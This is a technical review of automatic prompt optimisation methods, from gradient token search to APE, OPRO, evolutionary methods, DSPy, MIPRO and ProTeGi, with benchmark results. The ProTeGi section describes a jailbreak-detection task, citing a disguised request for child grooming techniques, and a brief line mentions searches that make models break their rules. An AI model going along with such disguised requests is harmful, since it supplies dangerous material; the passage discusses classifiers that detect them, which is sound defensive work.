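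The RLPrompt experiments used RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. Averaged over seven datasets of reviews and news articles, a five-token RLPrompt scored 75.8%, fine-tuning 69.5%, soft prompt tuning 69.2%, a hand-written prompt 68.6% and AutoPrompt 56.7%. AutoPrompt's poor result suggests that its gradient estimates are unreliable with so few examples. Fine-tuning still did better than RLPrompt on news topics, five-way review ratings and additional datasets with many classes.

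RLPrompt needs no gradients from the target model, so in principle it works through an API. However, its reward for classification requires the probability of each label, which an API that returns only text does not provide. The largest target model in the experiments was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Why nonsense works

The main objection to these methods is that the prompts are often unreadable. A person can't tell from "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" how the model will handle an unusual review, or correct the prompt if the model does something wrong. Deng and colleagues tested whether readable prompts perform worse by restricting their policy to fluent text for the task of rewriting Yelp reviews in a positive or negative tone. Fluent prompts such as "I love my life (" did much worse than nonsense like "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", and the score for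 preserving the meaning of the original sentence dropped from 72.1 to 52.4.

*Unnatural language processing* (2023) gives a similar example for facts. The prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than "belongs to the continent of" for getting OPT-1.3b, an open model from Meta, to name a place's continent. The study found differences between nonsense and ordinary prompts at every stage of the model's processing, and suggests that models have by chance developed a separate pathway for ill-formed text. It does not explain why the nonsense works better.

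Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, have a less mysterious explanation. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, continued 208 passages from Wikipedia, and for each one found a ten-token string that produced exactly the same continuation. Then they deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens:

- About a fifth of the tokens did nothing, probably because the search had to fill ten places.
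- The last token was almost impossible to replace. It usually led naturally into the continuation, as in ordinary text.
- Some other tokens were keywords with only a few possible substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The rest were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace but which the model still needed.
- Shuffling the tokens ruined the result even when the last one stayed in place, so the strings are not just bags of keywords.

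Ordinary prompts behaved similarly. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues deleted an average of 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. This suggests that nonsense prompts exploit the way models process all text, although there could still be internal differences like those the 2023 study found. Each nonsense string only had to produce one particular sentence, whereas a prompt from AutoPrompt has to work for every input in a task. However, the 15-model replication found that AutoPrompt's prompts also concentrate their information in the last token. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that models filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the remaining words.

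Other researchers have used similar searches to make models break their rules.

### Whether unreadable prompts carry over

A prompt made of tokens can be tried on any model but may not work well on all of them. In the replication by Rakotonirina and colleagues, prompts that AutoPrompt had found for BERT-base scored 50.1% on that model, 47.0% on BERT-large, 32.3% on T5-Large and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. Their average over all 15 models was 26.9%, no better than always giving the most common answer. One likely reason is that the search combines word fragments into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens.

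Searching with two models helped a little when BERT-base proposed the replacements and T5-Large chose between them, raising the average to 29.5%. Another pair, T5-Large and GPT-2 Medium, averaged only 16.0%, so the result depends heavily on which models the developer combines.

Deng and colleagues found that prompts carried over much better on SST-2. A two-token prompt trained on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, and one trained on GPT-2 Medium scored 90.5% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts did worse when moved from large models to small ones. The two studies used different search methods, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. A review has only two possible labels, so guessing is right about half the time, whereas the fact test requires one exact word out of about 11,500.

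### GReaTer: gradients through the model's reasoning

AutoPrompt computes its loss from the word that the model puts in the blank. Models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a loss on the first word after the prompt would measure the wrong thing. Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in *GREATER*, adapted the gradient search to this case. Their method, GReaTer, improves one position in the prompt at a time:

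1. The target model reads five example questions, each followed by the prompt up to that position, and lists its ten most likely next tokens for each. Only tokens on all five lists become candidates, which keeps them relevant to the task and fairly natural.
2. The model answers the training questions with the current prompt and writes out its reasoning $r$.
3. The program adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and reads off the probabilities of possible answers. The loss is low when the correct answer is probable. A smaller term penalises unnatural prompts.
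4. Back-propagation gives a gradient for each candidate token. The program tests the three most promising ones with forward passes and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The gradient passes through the whole text, including $r$, back to the prompt. But the model has already chosen the tokens in $r$, so the gradient shows how the prompt affects the answer given that reasoning, not how a different prompt would change the reasoning.

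Das and colleagues tested GReaTer on two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On 21 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Llama averaged 62.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.7% with GReaTer's prompts. Gemma's average rose from 71.7% to 76.6%. On GSM8K, Llama gained 3.0 points and Gemma gained 0.8, and with 1,319 questions Gemma's gain could easily be chance. Llama's GSM8K prompt differs from the seed prompt by only two words and a comma, with "proper logical reasoning" changed to "your knowledge reasoning", so some of its gain over "Let's think step by step" may come from the seed prompt.

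AutoPrompt did much worse than GReaTer on a task that requires several steps. When Llama had to keep track of five objects as people swapped them, it scored 38% with AutoPrompt's prompt and 70% with GReaTer's. The scores were closer on film recommendations, at 51% and 56%.

GReaTer also beat methods in which a language model writes or criticises the prompt. In the main comparison, those methods used the same small model as their optimiser, a disadvantage for them because small models write poor criticism. Das and colleagues therefore also tested prompts written by larger models such as GPT-4. On five tasks with Llama, the best set of these averaged 62.8%, compared with 71.6% for GReaTer's prompts. But the larger models' prompts came from earlier papers, so the searches that produced them had probably not used Llama. Nearly half of GReaTer's lead came from the object-tracking task.

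GReaTer's prompts are easier to understand than AutoPrompt's, but they are not fluent. For counting objects, it found "Use only addition. Add think step by step.", which is a sensible strategy but ungrammatical. For film recommendations, Das and colleagues started one search from "Use no thinking just feeling." The resulting prompt included "NO CHATTY CHAT" and scored 55%, compared with 56% for the search from the normal seed prompt. Prompts found with Llama transferred fairly well to Gemma-2-9B, where they averaged 76.2%, slightly more than the 75.4% of prompts found with Gemma itself. Gemma's prompts transferred less well, averaging 64.6% on Llama, 7 points less than Llama's own.

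On the same equipment, a GReaTer search on the film task took about 5 hours, compared with about 14 for TextGrad, which uses written feedback. Like AutoPrompt, though, GReaTer needs the model's weights. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues consider the original aim of such searches, replacing hand-written prompts, somewhat obsolete now that models respond well to ordinary instructions. GReaTer's results suggest that gradient search is still useful for small models, though the gains were already smaller for Gemma than for Llama. In *GREATERPROMPT*, an open-source toolkit from the same research group, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) recommend gradient search for small models that developers run themselves. For large models behind an API, they recommend methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt.

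## Having a language model propose prompts and keeping the best scorer

A developer with only API access cannot compute gradients but can ask a language model to write prompts. Researchers who prefer this approach argue that a capable model can already write instructions because it was trained on a large amount of human writing. Its suggestions are readable, and the developer can score them on real examples and keep the best one.

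Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, compare a language model to a computer whose programs are instructions in ordinary language. People can't see how the model processes an instruction, so they can only judge the instruction by running it.

### APE: working back from examples to the instruction

Zhou and colleagues call their method Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. Suppose the task is to turn singular nouns into plurals.

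1. The program gives the optimiser model a few input and output pairs, such as "cat" and "cats", and asks which instruction would produce them. It samples about 50 answers.
2. The target model follows each candidate instruction on training examples, and the score is the share it gets right. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring by the probability of the correct answer, but this predicted test accuracy less well.
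3. To save calls, the program tries every candidate on a small batch first. It drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples.
4. Optionally, the optimiser model paraphrases the winners, and the program scores the new versions.

The optional paraphrasing step raised the average quality of the candidates for about three rounds but usually left the best instruction unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues omitted it by default. Selecting among candidates mattered more. An earlier method that took the model's suggestion without comparing alternatives did worse than APE on all 24 tasks in the main test, and APE's accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 128, though by less each time.

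Those 24 tasks were short language exercises, and the target model was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and human-written ones 0.749. APE's instructions did at least as well as the human ones on all 24 tasks and on 17 of 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. People had checked the human instructions for correctness but apparently had not tuned them against a score, whereas APE tunes its own this way.

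APE also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step." It found a longer sentence, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", that raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%. The gain did not carry over to PaLM 2-L, for which Yang and colleagues measured 58.8% with APE's sentence and 71.8% with the original.

The highest-scoring prompt can also be a bad one if the score measures the wrong thing. When Zhou and colleagues scored instructions only on whether the answers were truthful, some of the top-scoring ones made the model reply "No comment", which is never false but doesn't answer the question.

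### OPRO: showing the model its earlier attempts

In APE, the optimiser model writes its first candidates without any information about how other instructions scored. Yang and colleagues supply that information. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), builds a new request to the optimiser model at every step, which they call the meta-prompt. It contains:

- the 20 best instructions so far, each with its training accuracy rounded to a whole number, in order from worst to best
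- three random training examples, with a mark showing where the instruction will go
- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

The program samples eight new instructions, scores them and adds them to the list. Yang and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately. Listing the instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, probably because models tend to imitate text near the end of their input. The search did worse without the scores, and even worse without the examples. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also affected the search. At 0, the optimiser often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 or more it often ignored the list.

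With PaLM 2-L as the target model, the search started from "Let's solve the problem.", which scored 60.8% on the GSM8K test set. Within six steps it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", appeared at step 107 and scored 80.2%. The last hundred steps, with up to 800 more candidates, gained about 4 points. The gain over "Let's think step by step." was 8.4 points for PaLM 2-L but only 4.1 for text-bison, a related model trained to follow instructions.

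On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than 5 points on 19 of 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Each search used at most about 50 examples, so getting one more example right raised training accuracy by about 2 points or more. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy.

Yang and colleagues disagree with Zhou and colleagues about whether repeated rounds help. They sampled 50 instructions for GSM8K at once, without any history, and none beat the starting instruction. The disagreement may come from the different tasks. To form plurals, a model needs little more than a plain description of the task, and a model can infer that description from examples. "Let's do the math!" describes almost nothing, so the program probably has to find such phrases by trial and error.

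Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is relevant to ProTeGi, in which a model criticises the prompt in words. They replaced the random examples in the meta-prompt with questions that earlier instructions had got wrong, and the results were similar. Apparently, showing a model the errors is not enough for it to work out what caused them.

### When the optimiser model is weak

OPRO depends on a model that can see a pattern in a list of scored instructions. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with weaker models, using each as both optimiser and target:

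| GSM8K accuracy (%) | "Let's think step by step" | The same with two worked examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 |

OPRO helped Gemini Pro and the smallest Llama model, but the other three models did worse with it than with a simple handwritten prompt. Its final prompt for Llama 2 70B was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. Because each model served as both optimiser and target, the table alone doesn't show which role caused the failures. When Zhang and colleagues kept Llama 2 13B as the optimiser and made Gemini Pro the target, accuracy rose by only about 5%, which suggests that the weak optimiser limited the search.

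Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the meta-prompt. With Llama 2 13B as the optimiser, four versions led to accuracies from 10.4% to 31.2%, so a developer may end up tuning the meta-prompt by hand instead of the prompt. The Gemini Pro search took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for running the plain instruction. All these models date from 2023, and small models have improved a lot since, so the result is better read as a warning about weak optimisers than about models of a particular size.

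### Breeding prompts: EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, combine and alter them, and keep the best. They normally change each element of a solution independently, which would turn a sentence into nonsense. In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model do the combining and altering instead, so the prompts stay readable. They tried two evolutionary algorithms, starting with a mixture of human-written and model-written prompts.

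In the genetic algorithm, the program picks two parent prompts at random, with better prompts more likely to be chosen. If prompt $i$ has score $s_i$, its chance of selection is

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The program chooses each parent prompt with probability proportional to its score, so three prompts scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. The optimiser model then combines phrases from both parents into a new prompt (crossover) and changes some of the wording (mutation). The program scores the children and, when there are as many children as parents, keeps the better half of the combined group. Weighting the choice of parents by score made little difference, with an average of 48.17 over two tasks, compared with 47.50 when all prompts had an equal chance.

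Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. It takes three solutions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes a new one as $y = a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ is a scaling factor. Guo and colleagues translated this into instructions for the optimiser model:

1. Find the parts where two randomly chosen prompts differ. This corresponds to $b - c$.
2. Rewrite only those parts.
3. Work the rewritten parts into the best prompt found so far, which plays the role of $a$.
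4. Cross the result with the prompt whose turn it is. The higher scorer of the new prompt and that one survives.

The optimiser keeps wording shared by two surviving prompts because that wording is probably useful. Accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective was 75.6% with this rule and 69.9% when the optimiser could rewrite everything.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write prompts for Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Over seven classification datasets, Alpaca averaged 71.1% accuracy with human-written prompts, 73.8% with APE and 77.1% with differential evolution. About three quarters of differential evolution's 6-point gain over the human prompts came from two datasets. One involved classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where the human prompt scored 49.8%, about chance. On film reviews, where the human prompt already scored 93.7%, the gain was about 1 point.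 In a single run on 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with GPT-3.5 as the target, differential evolution gained an average of 3.5 points over "Let's think step by step", and 25 on the best task.

Yang and colleagues object that EvoPrompt gives its optimiser no examples of the task. When they started it from two generic instructions on GSM8K, both of its algorithms lowered accuracy. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but their explanation is plausible, and starting EvoPrompt from task-specific instructions helped on another task.

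Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, went further and let the instructions for changing prompts evolve too. Each of the 50 members of their population has two task prompts, which the target model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program picks two members, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. If $P$ is a task prompt and $M$ a mutation prompt, the altered version is

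$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P),$$

where the plus sign joins the two texts. The mutation prompt can change in the same way, $M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$, where $H$ is a fixed request to summarise and improve it.

These are two of the nine ways to create a new prompt, and the program picks one at random each time. Others have the model continue a list of the current prompts, or show it a correct solution and ask what instruction led to it. There is also a 10% chance of crossover, which here means replacing a task prompt with one from another member of the population.

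With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO and 77.9% for APE. On a hate speech dataset, it scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple human-written prompt. It also needed a lot of computation, since scoring a population of 50 on 100 questions for 20 to 30 generations takes 100,000 to 150,000 rollouts, each with two model calls.

Promptbreeder's winning GSM8K prompt was the word "SOLUTION", which is not a good instruction and so weakens the argument that capable models write good ones. Fernando and colleagues also found in early trials that the model did not understand scores and copied existing prompts, although OPRO relies on showing scores to the model. These methods may therefore succeed largely because they test many varied candidates, and the optimiser's skill may matter mainly because it keeps the candidates sensible.

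### DSPy: demonstrations from the model's own correct answers

All four methods focus mainly on the wording of the instruction. Other researchers think the choice of demonstrations matters more. They point out that scoring prompts on labelled examples also produces demonstrations without extra work, because the target model writes out its reasoning and answers some of the examples correctly.

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, built a programming framework around this idea. It is meant for systems that call a language model several times. To answer a hard question, for example, one call might write a search query, and another might read the passages that come back and write the answer. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each step, called a module, and DSPy collects demonstrations as follows:

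1. It runs the whole system on a training question and records the input and output of every module.
2. It checks the final answer with the developer's metric.
3. If the answer passes, each recorded input and output becomes a possible demonstration for its module. If it fails, DSPy discards the run.

DSPy uses the steps that led to a correct final answer as demonstrations, so nobody has to write example search queries or label them as good or bad. This assumes the steps were sound, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. DSPy can also build many random sets of these demonstrations, score each on validation data and keep the best.

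Khattab and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 improved from 33% to 82% on arithmetic word problems and Llama 2 13B from 9% to 47%, after minutes to tens of minutes of optimisation. Some of the improvement came from changes to the program, such as having the model reason before it answers, so these figures overstate the effect of the demonstrations alone.

### MIPRO: searching instructions and demonstrations together

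Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, added instructions to this search. Their optimiser, MIPRO, works in three stages:

1. It collects several sets of demonstrations for each module in the way DSPy does.
2. It has a language model write several instructions for each module. To help, it can provide a summary of the dataset, a summary of what the program does, some demonstrations, and earlier instructions with their scores.
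3. It searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstration sets.

The third stage is the difficult one. A system with two modules, and ten instructions and ten demonstration sets for each, has $10^4$ combinations. The metric also scores only the final answer, so when a combination does badly, nothing indicates which module was responsible. MIPRO uses a Bayesian model, a statistical model that updates its estimates after every trial. The particular algorithm, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past trials into good and bad by score. For each option $c$, it estimates how common the option is among the good trials, $l(c)$, and among the bad ones, $g(c)$, and favours options for which

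$$\frac{l(c)}{g(c)}$$

is large. If an instruction appears in 40% of the good trials and 10% of the bad ones, the ratio is 4, and the search will try it more often. The version in MIPRO also takes account of how choices work together, in case an instruction is good only with certain demonstrations.

Each trial scores a combination on a small random batch of examples, which saves compute but makes the score noisy. MIPRO periodically takes the combinations with the highest average scores and tests them on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those. It writes all its instructions before the search begins, so unlike OPRO it can't use the trial results to write better ones.

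MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven programs with Llama-3-8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues concluded that demonstrations were often essential for the largest gains, that instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules, and that optimising both usually worked best. DSPy now includes a second version, MIPROv2, which can optimise both instructions and demonstrations or only the instructions. By default, it uses up to four demonstrations from the model's own runs and up to four from the labelled data. It became a standard baseline for later methods, including GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues report does better.

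### Comparing instructions with demonstrations

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* They tested all 30 combinations of five ways to choose the instruction and six ways to choose demonstrations on more than 20 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They used a fifth of each task's examples for the search and the rest for the final test. Each search could score at most 32 candidates. The demonstrations, three per prompt, came from the target model's own correct answers.

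The table gives average test accuracy for three target models. The seed instruction was "Let's think step by step", and the optimised one came from ProTeGi, the best instruction method overall on PaLM 2. To search for demonstrations, the program started with random sets and repeatedly swapped one example in the best set for another.

| Test accuracy (%) | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
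|---|---|---|---|
| Seed instruction, no demonstrations | 60.3 | 63.1 | 75.1 |
| Optimised instruction, no demonstrations | 68.1 | 65.9 | 80.4 |
| Seed instruction, random demonstrations | 66.9 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Seed instruction, searched demonstrations | 72.9 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| Optimised instruction, searched demonstrations | 77.3 | 79.0 | 84.5 |

On all three models, searching for demonstrations gained more than rewriting the instruction, though the difference was only 2 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the strongest of them. Doing both was best, but the last row uses up to twice as many evaluations as either method alone. Wan and colleagues also tried dividing 32 evaluations between the two methods. Every split they tried beat using all 32 on one method, and the best split nearly matched the result from the doubled budget.

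Searched demonstrations also generalised better, with a smaller gap between validation and test accuracy. On MMLU, PaLM 2 scored 72.8% with searched demonstrations and the seed instruction, and 72.3% when ProTeGi had also optimised the instruction, so the extra step did not raise accuracy.

This seems to be because models copy a worked example more reliably than they follow a description of it. On a task of tracking seven objects as people swap them, good demonstrations raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 38% to 86%. On a sarcasm detection task, where step-by-step reasoning hurts performance, the best demonstrations gave direct answers, and the model answered directly despite an instruction to reason step by step.

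Wan and colleagues then found that many of the optimised instructions already contained examples that the optimiser model had copied from the training data. One ProTeGi prompt, for a task about adjective order, scored 84.5% in full, 80.5% with only its copied examples and 71.0% with the examples removed. Some of the gains that researchers credit to better instructions may therefore come from examples included by accident.

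The budget of 32 favours demonstrations somewhat, since OPRO by default scores up to 1,600 instructions. However, when Wan and colleagues halved the budget for demonstrations on PaLM 2, the demonstrations still beat the optimised instructions. Other comparisons also give the methods unequal amounts of data. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), the method that optimised only instructions used at most 15 training examples in each of eight passes, while MIPRO had up to 200 training and 300 validation examples.

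### What later work found

The software library *promptolution* (2025) adds demonstrations by random search after methods like OPRO and EvoPrompt have finished, because those methods ignore them. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) treats each set of demonstrations as a slot machine with an unknown payout. Its method keeps a shortlist of promising sets and tests only sets from this shortlist or from the current best. It also assumes that a set's score is a linear function of its features, so testing one set gives information about others. The method made 87% fewer model calls than the best existing methods, without losing accuracy.

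Good instructions can make demonstrations redundant. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes a method that writes and optimises a "skill", meaning guidance for one kind of task. With plain prompting, four demonstrations raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 70.5% to 79.0% on SQuAD, a reading test. With an optimised skill on another question-answering dataset, accuracy was about 61% whether the skill was built from one demonstration or four. These results come from different datasets and aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that good instructions and good demonstrations convey some of the same information.

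*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that results depend heavily on the order of the demonstrations as well as on which ones are chosen, and that using many of them reduces this sensitivity. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) questions whether the sensitivity falls in this way for reasoning tasks, arguing that long lists of worked solutions need a deliberate order, like a curriculum, and that choosing examples similar to the question fails. Wan and colleagues had already found that similar examples did no better than random ones on PaLM 2 (66.1% against 66.9%).

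### Demonstrations and models that reason at length

The target models in Wan and colleagues' comparison date from before late 2024, when training in long reasoning became common. Worked examples can harm models trained this way. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested such models on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The examples were high-quality solutions to related problems. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller losses there amount to a problem or two, but the larger ones are too big to dismiss. Unfamiliar style can't fully explain the losses, because some of the models had learned from solutions by the same model that wrote the examples.

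Recent models still learn from demonstrations when they have little or no room to reason first. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on working out positions in a hidden network from a sequence of words, with reasoning off or set to low and replies limited to 16 tokens. The stronger models improved substantially as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. A developer who needs short, immediate answers therefore still has reason to search for demonstrations. If the model reasons at length, the candidates should include the prompt without demonstrations, since it may well score best.

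## Criticising the prompt in words: how ProTeGi works

A prompt that fails on 30 questions out of 100 scores 70% whatever the cause, such as a word in the instruction that the target model misreads or a kind of input that the instruction doesn't cover. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, call searches that ignore the cause "directionless", and they include APE among them. Their method, ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), has a language model read the failures and explain them, so that the next version of the prompt can correct the fault. They also prefer to start from a person's rough draft, which takes only a moment to write, whereas APE has a model work out the instruction from examples.

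The name "textual gradient" comes from an analogy with ordinary training, which moves the weights opposite to the gradient. In ProTeGi, a written comment describes what is wrong with the prompt, and the optimiser model edits the prompt to fix it. The analogy is loose, since a comment has no magnitude and may be mistaken. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* and concluded that it does not explain how such methods behave.

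### One round of the search

Suppose the task is to decide whether online comments are hate speech, and the seed prompt is "Is the following text hate speech?" One round goes as follows:

1. The target model answers 64 random training examples with the current prompt, and the program collects the ones it gets wrong.
2. The program sends these errors to the optimiser model in groups of four, together with the prompt, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have got them wrong. Each reason is a textual gradient.
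3. For each reason, the program sends the prompt, the four errors and the reason, and asks for an improved prompt.
4. The optimiser model paraphrases each improved prompt twice.
5. The program draws eight of the resulting candidates at random.
6. It scores them on training examples and keeps the best four. In the next round, each of the four goes through the same steps, and the program again keeps the best four of all the new candidates.

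Keeping several prompts from one round to the next is called beam search. It lets the search continue from other prompts if the best one in a round leads to no further improvement.

Each group of four errors produces four edited prompts and eight paraphrases of them. The program discards part of this pool before testing any of it, including some of the edits that respond most directly to the feedback.

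When the optimiser model edits the prompt, its input includes both the errors and the suggested reason for them. This may explain why Wan and colleagues found training examples in ProTeGi's finished prompts.

Pryzant and colleagues ran six rounds, with GPT-3.5 as both target and optimiser. They set the temperature to 0 for classification and to 1 for writing feedback and prompts. They used the same requests for every task and did not tune any settings.

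### How the feedback can go wrong

One task was to detect jailbreaks, messages meant to make an AI system break its own rules. The seed prompt defined a jailbreak as "an attempt by a user to break through an AI system's protections". In one training example, a user asked for a list of common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The correct label was "yes", but the target model answered "no".

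The optimiser model's feedback was that the prompt failed because it was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks". A good edit would have explained that a request for harmful material counts as a jailbreak even if the user gives an innocent excuse. Instead, the edit made the prompt much narrower. The new version began "Classify whether a message is related to child grooming", so it would get the failed example right but would probably miss almost every other jailbreak in the dataset.

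A paraphrase of the same seed prompt kept the original task and only reworded the definition. Paraphrasing can't correct a misunderstanding, but it is unlikely to change the task.

In a second published example, the edit reversed the labels, an error that is easier to miss. The task, from the Liar dataset, is to judge whether a politician's statement is a lie, and the seed prompt asked for "Yes" if it was a lie and "No" if it wasn't. The feedback was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases, which is reasonable. The edited prompt mentioned biases, but it also asked for "Yes" if the statement was true, so a model that followed it perfectly would get every label wrong.

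In the hate speech example, the feedback was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The edited prompt asked whether the text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. This is a sensible definition, but it has little to do with the feedback. Pryzant and colleagues think the model didn't use the feedback and relied on its background knowledge of hate speech.

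ProTeGi therefore depends on its scoring step to remove bad edits. This makes it more like APE or OPRO than the gradient analogy suggests, because it uses the feedback only to generate candidates and then selects among them by score.

### Choosing candidates with a bandit

After the first round, the program has to choose the best four of 32 candidates. Scoring each on 1,000 examples would take 32,000 calls a round. Scoring each on only 12 examples would take 384 calls, but the standard error for a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% would then be about 12 percentage points, which is more than the difference between most candidates.

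Pryzant and colleagues treat the choice among candidate prompts as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each candidate is a machine with an unknown average payout, and testing it on one random example is like pulling the lever once. In one version of the problem, a gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing, so every pull on a poor machine is a loss. Choosing a prompt is instead a best-arm identification problem, in which only the final choice matters, because nobody uses the answers that the target model gives during the search. The program can therefore use calls on mediocre prompts if this helps it pick the right ones at the end.

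ProTeGi's default rule is nevertheless UCB (upper confidence bound), which was designed for the gambler. At step $t$, the program tests the candidate with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the estimated score of prompt $p$ so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples used to test it, and $c$ is a constant, here 2. The second term is a bonus for candidates that the program has tested less. Suppose that at step 20 prompt A has scored 0.80 on 25 examples and prompt B has scored 0.70 on 16. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so A's total is $0.80 + 2\sqrt{3/25} = 1.49$ and B's is $0.70 + 2\sqrt{3/16} = 1.57$. The program tests B next, and it will return to A once B has had about 19 examples. With such a large bonus, a prompt that is 10 points worse still gets about three quarters as much testing.

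The obvious alternatives for best-arm identification are elimination methods. Successive rejects drops the worst candidate after each phase, and successive halving drops the worse half. Pryzant and colleagues expected successive rejects to win because it is provably optimal for finding the best arm. They compared the rules on two tasks using the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases that the model found:

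| F1 score | Equal testing | UCB | Successive rejects | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 25 tests per candidate | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Jailbreak, 50 tests per candidate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Liar, 25 tests per candidate | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Liar, 50 tests per candidate | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

UCB came first or tied for first in every row. Its lead over equal testing is surprisingly large given how evenly it spreads its tests. With three trials and 150 test examples, some of that lead could be luck.

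Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, disagree about UCB. They replaced it inside ProTeGi with two elimination methods and ran all three versions on 12 tasks with GPT-3.5, using only five tests per candidate. The first method drops a candidate as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. The second also predicts each candidate's score from its embedding, so testing one prompt also helps estimate the scores of similar prompts. UCB's average rank was 2.75, compared with 2.00 for the first method and 1.25 for the second, where 1 is best.

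The two results may both be right, because the testing budgets were so different. When Shi and colleagues chose from fixed pools of 30 prompts, the elimination methods clearly beat equal testing at five to ten tests per prompt, but all the methods did about equally well at 30 tests each. The choice of method therefore matters most when the budget is very small.

### What a search costs

The first round starts from one prompt and scores eight candidates. Each of the other five rounds starts from four prompts and scores 32, so the whole search scores

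$$8 + 5 \times 32 = 168$$

candidates. Pryzant and colleagues varied the budget from 12 to 50 tests per candidate, which comes to between 2,016 and 8,400 calls to the target model. Finding the errors takes more calls. The search expands 21 prompts ($1 + 5 \times 4$) on 64 examples each, which adds 1,344 calls and brings the total to between 3,360 and 9,744.

This leaves out a full test of the surviving prompts after each round and the calls to the optimiser model, which are fewer but longer because they contain the errors and the feedback. The search can take more than an hour even with a small budget, partly because providers limit each customer's requests per minute. Still, OPRO's default settings allow up to 418,000 calls for GSM8K, more than 40 times ProTeGi's upper figure. Most of ProTeGi's saving comes from testing fewer candidates on fewer examples, which any method could do, though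 the scores would be noisier.

### Results in 2023

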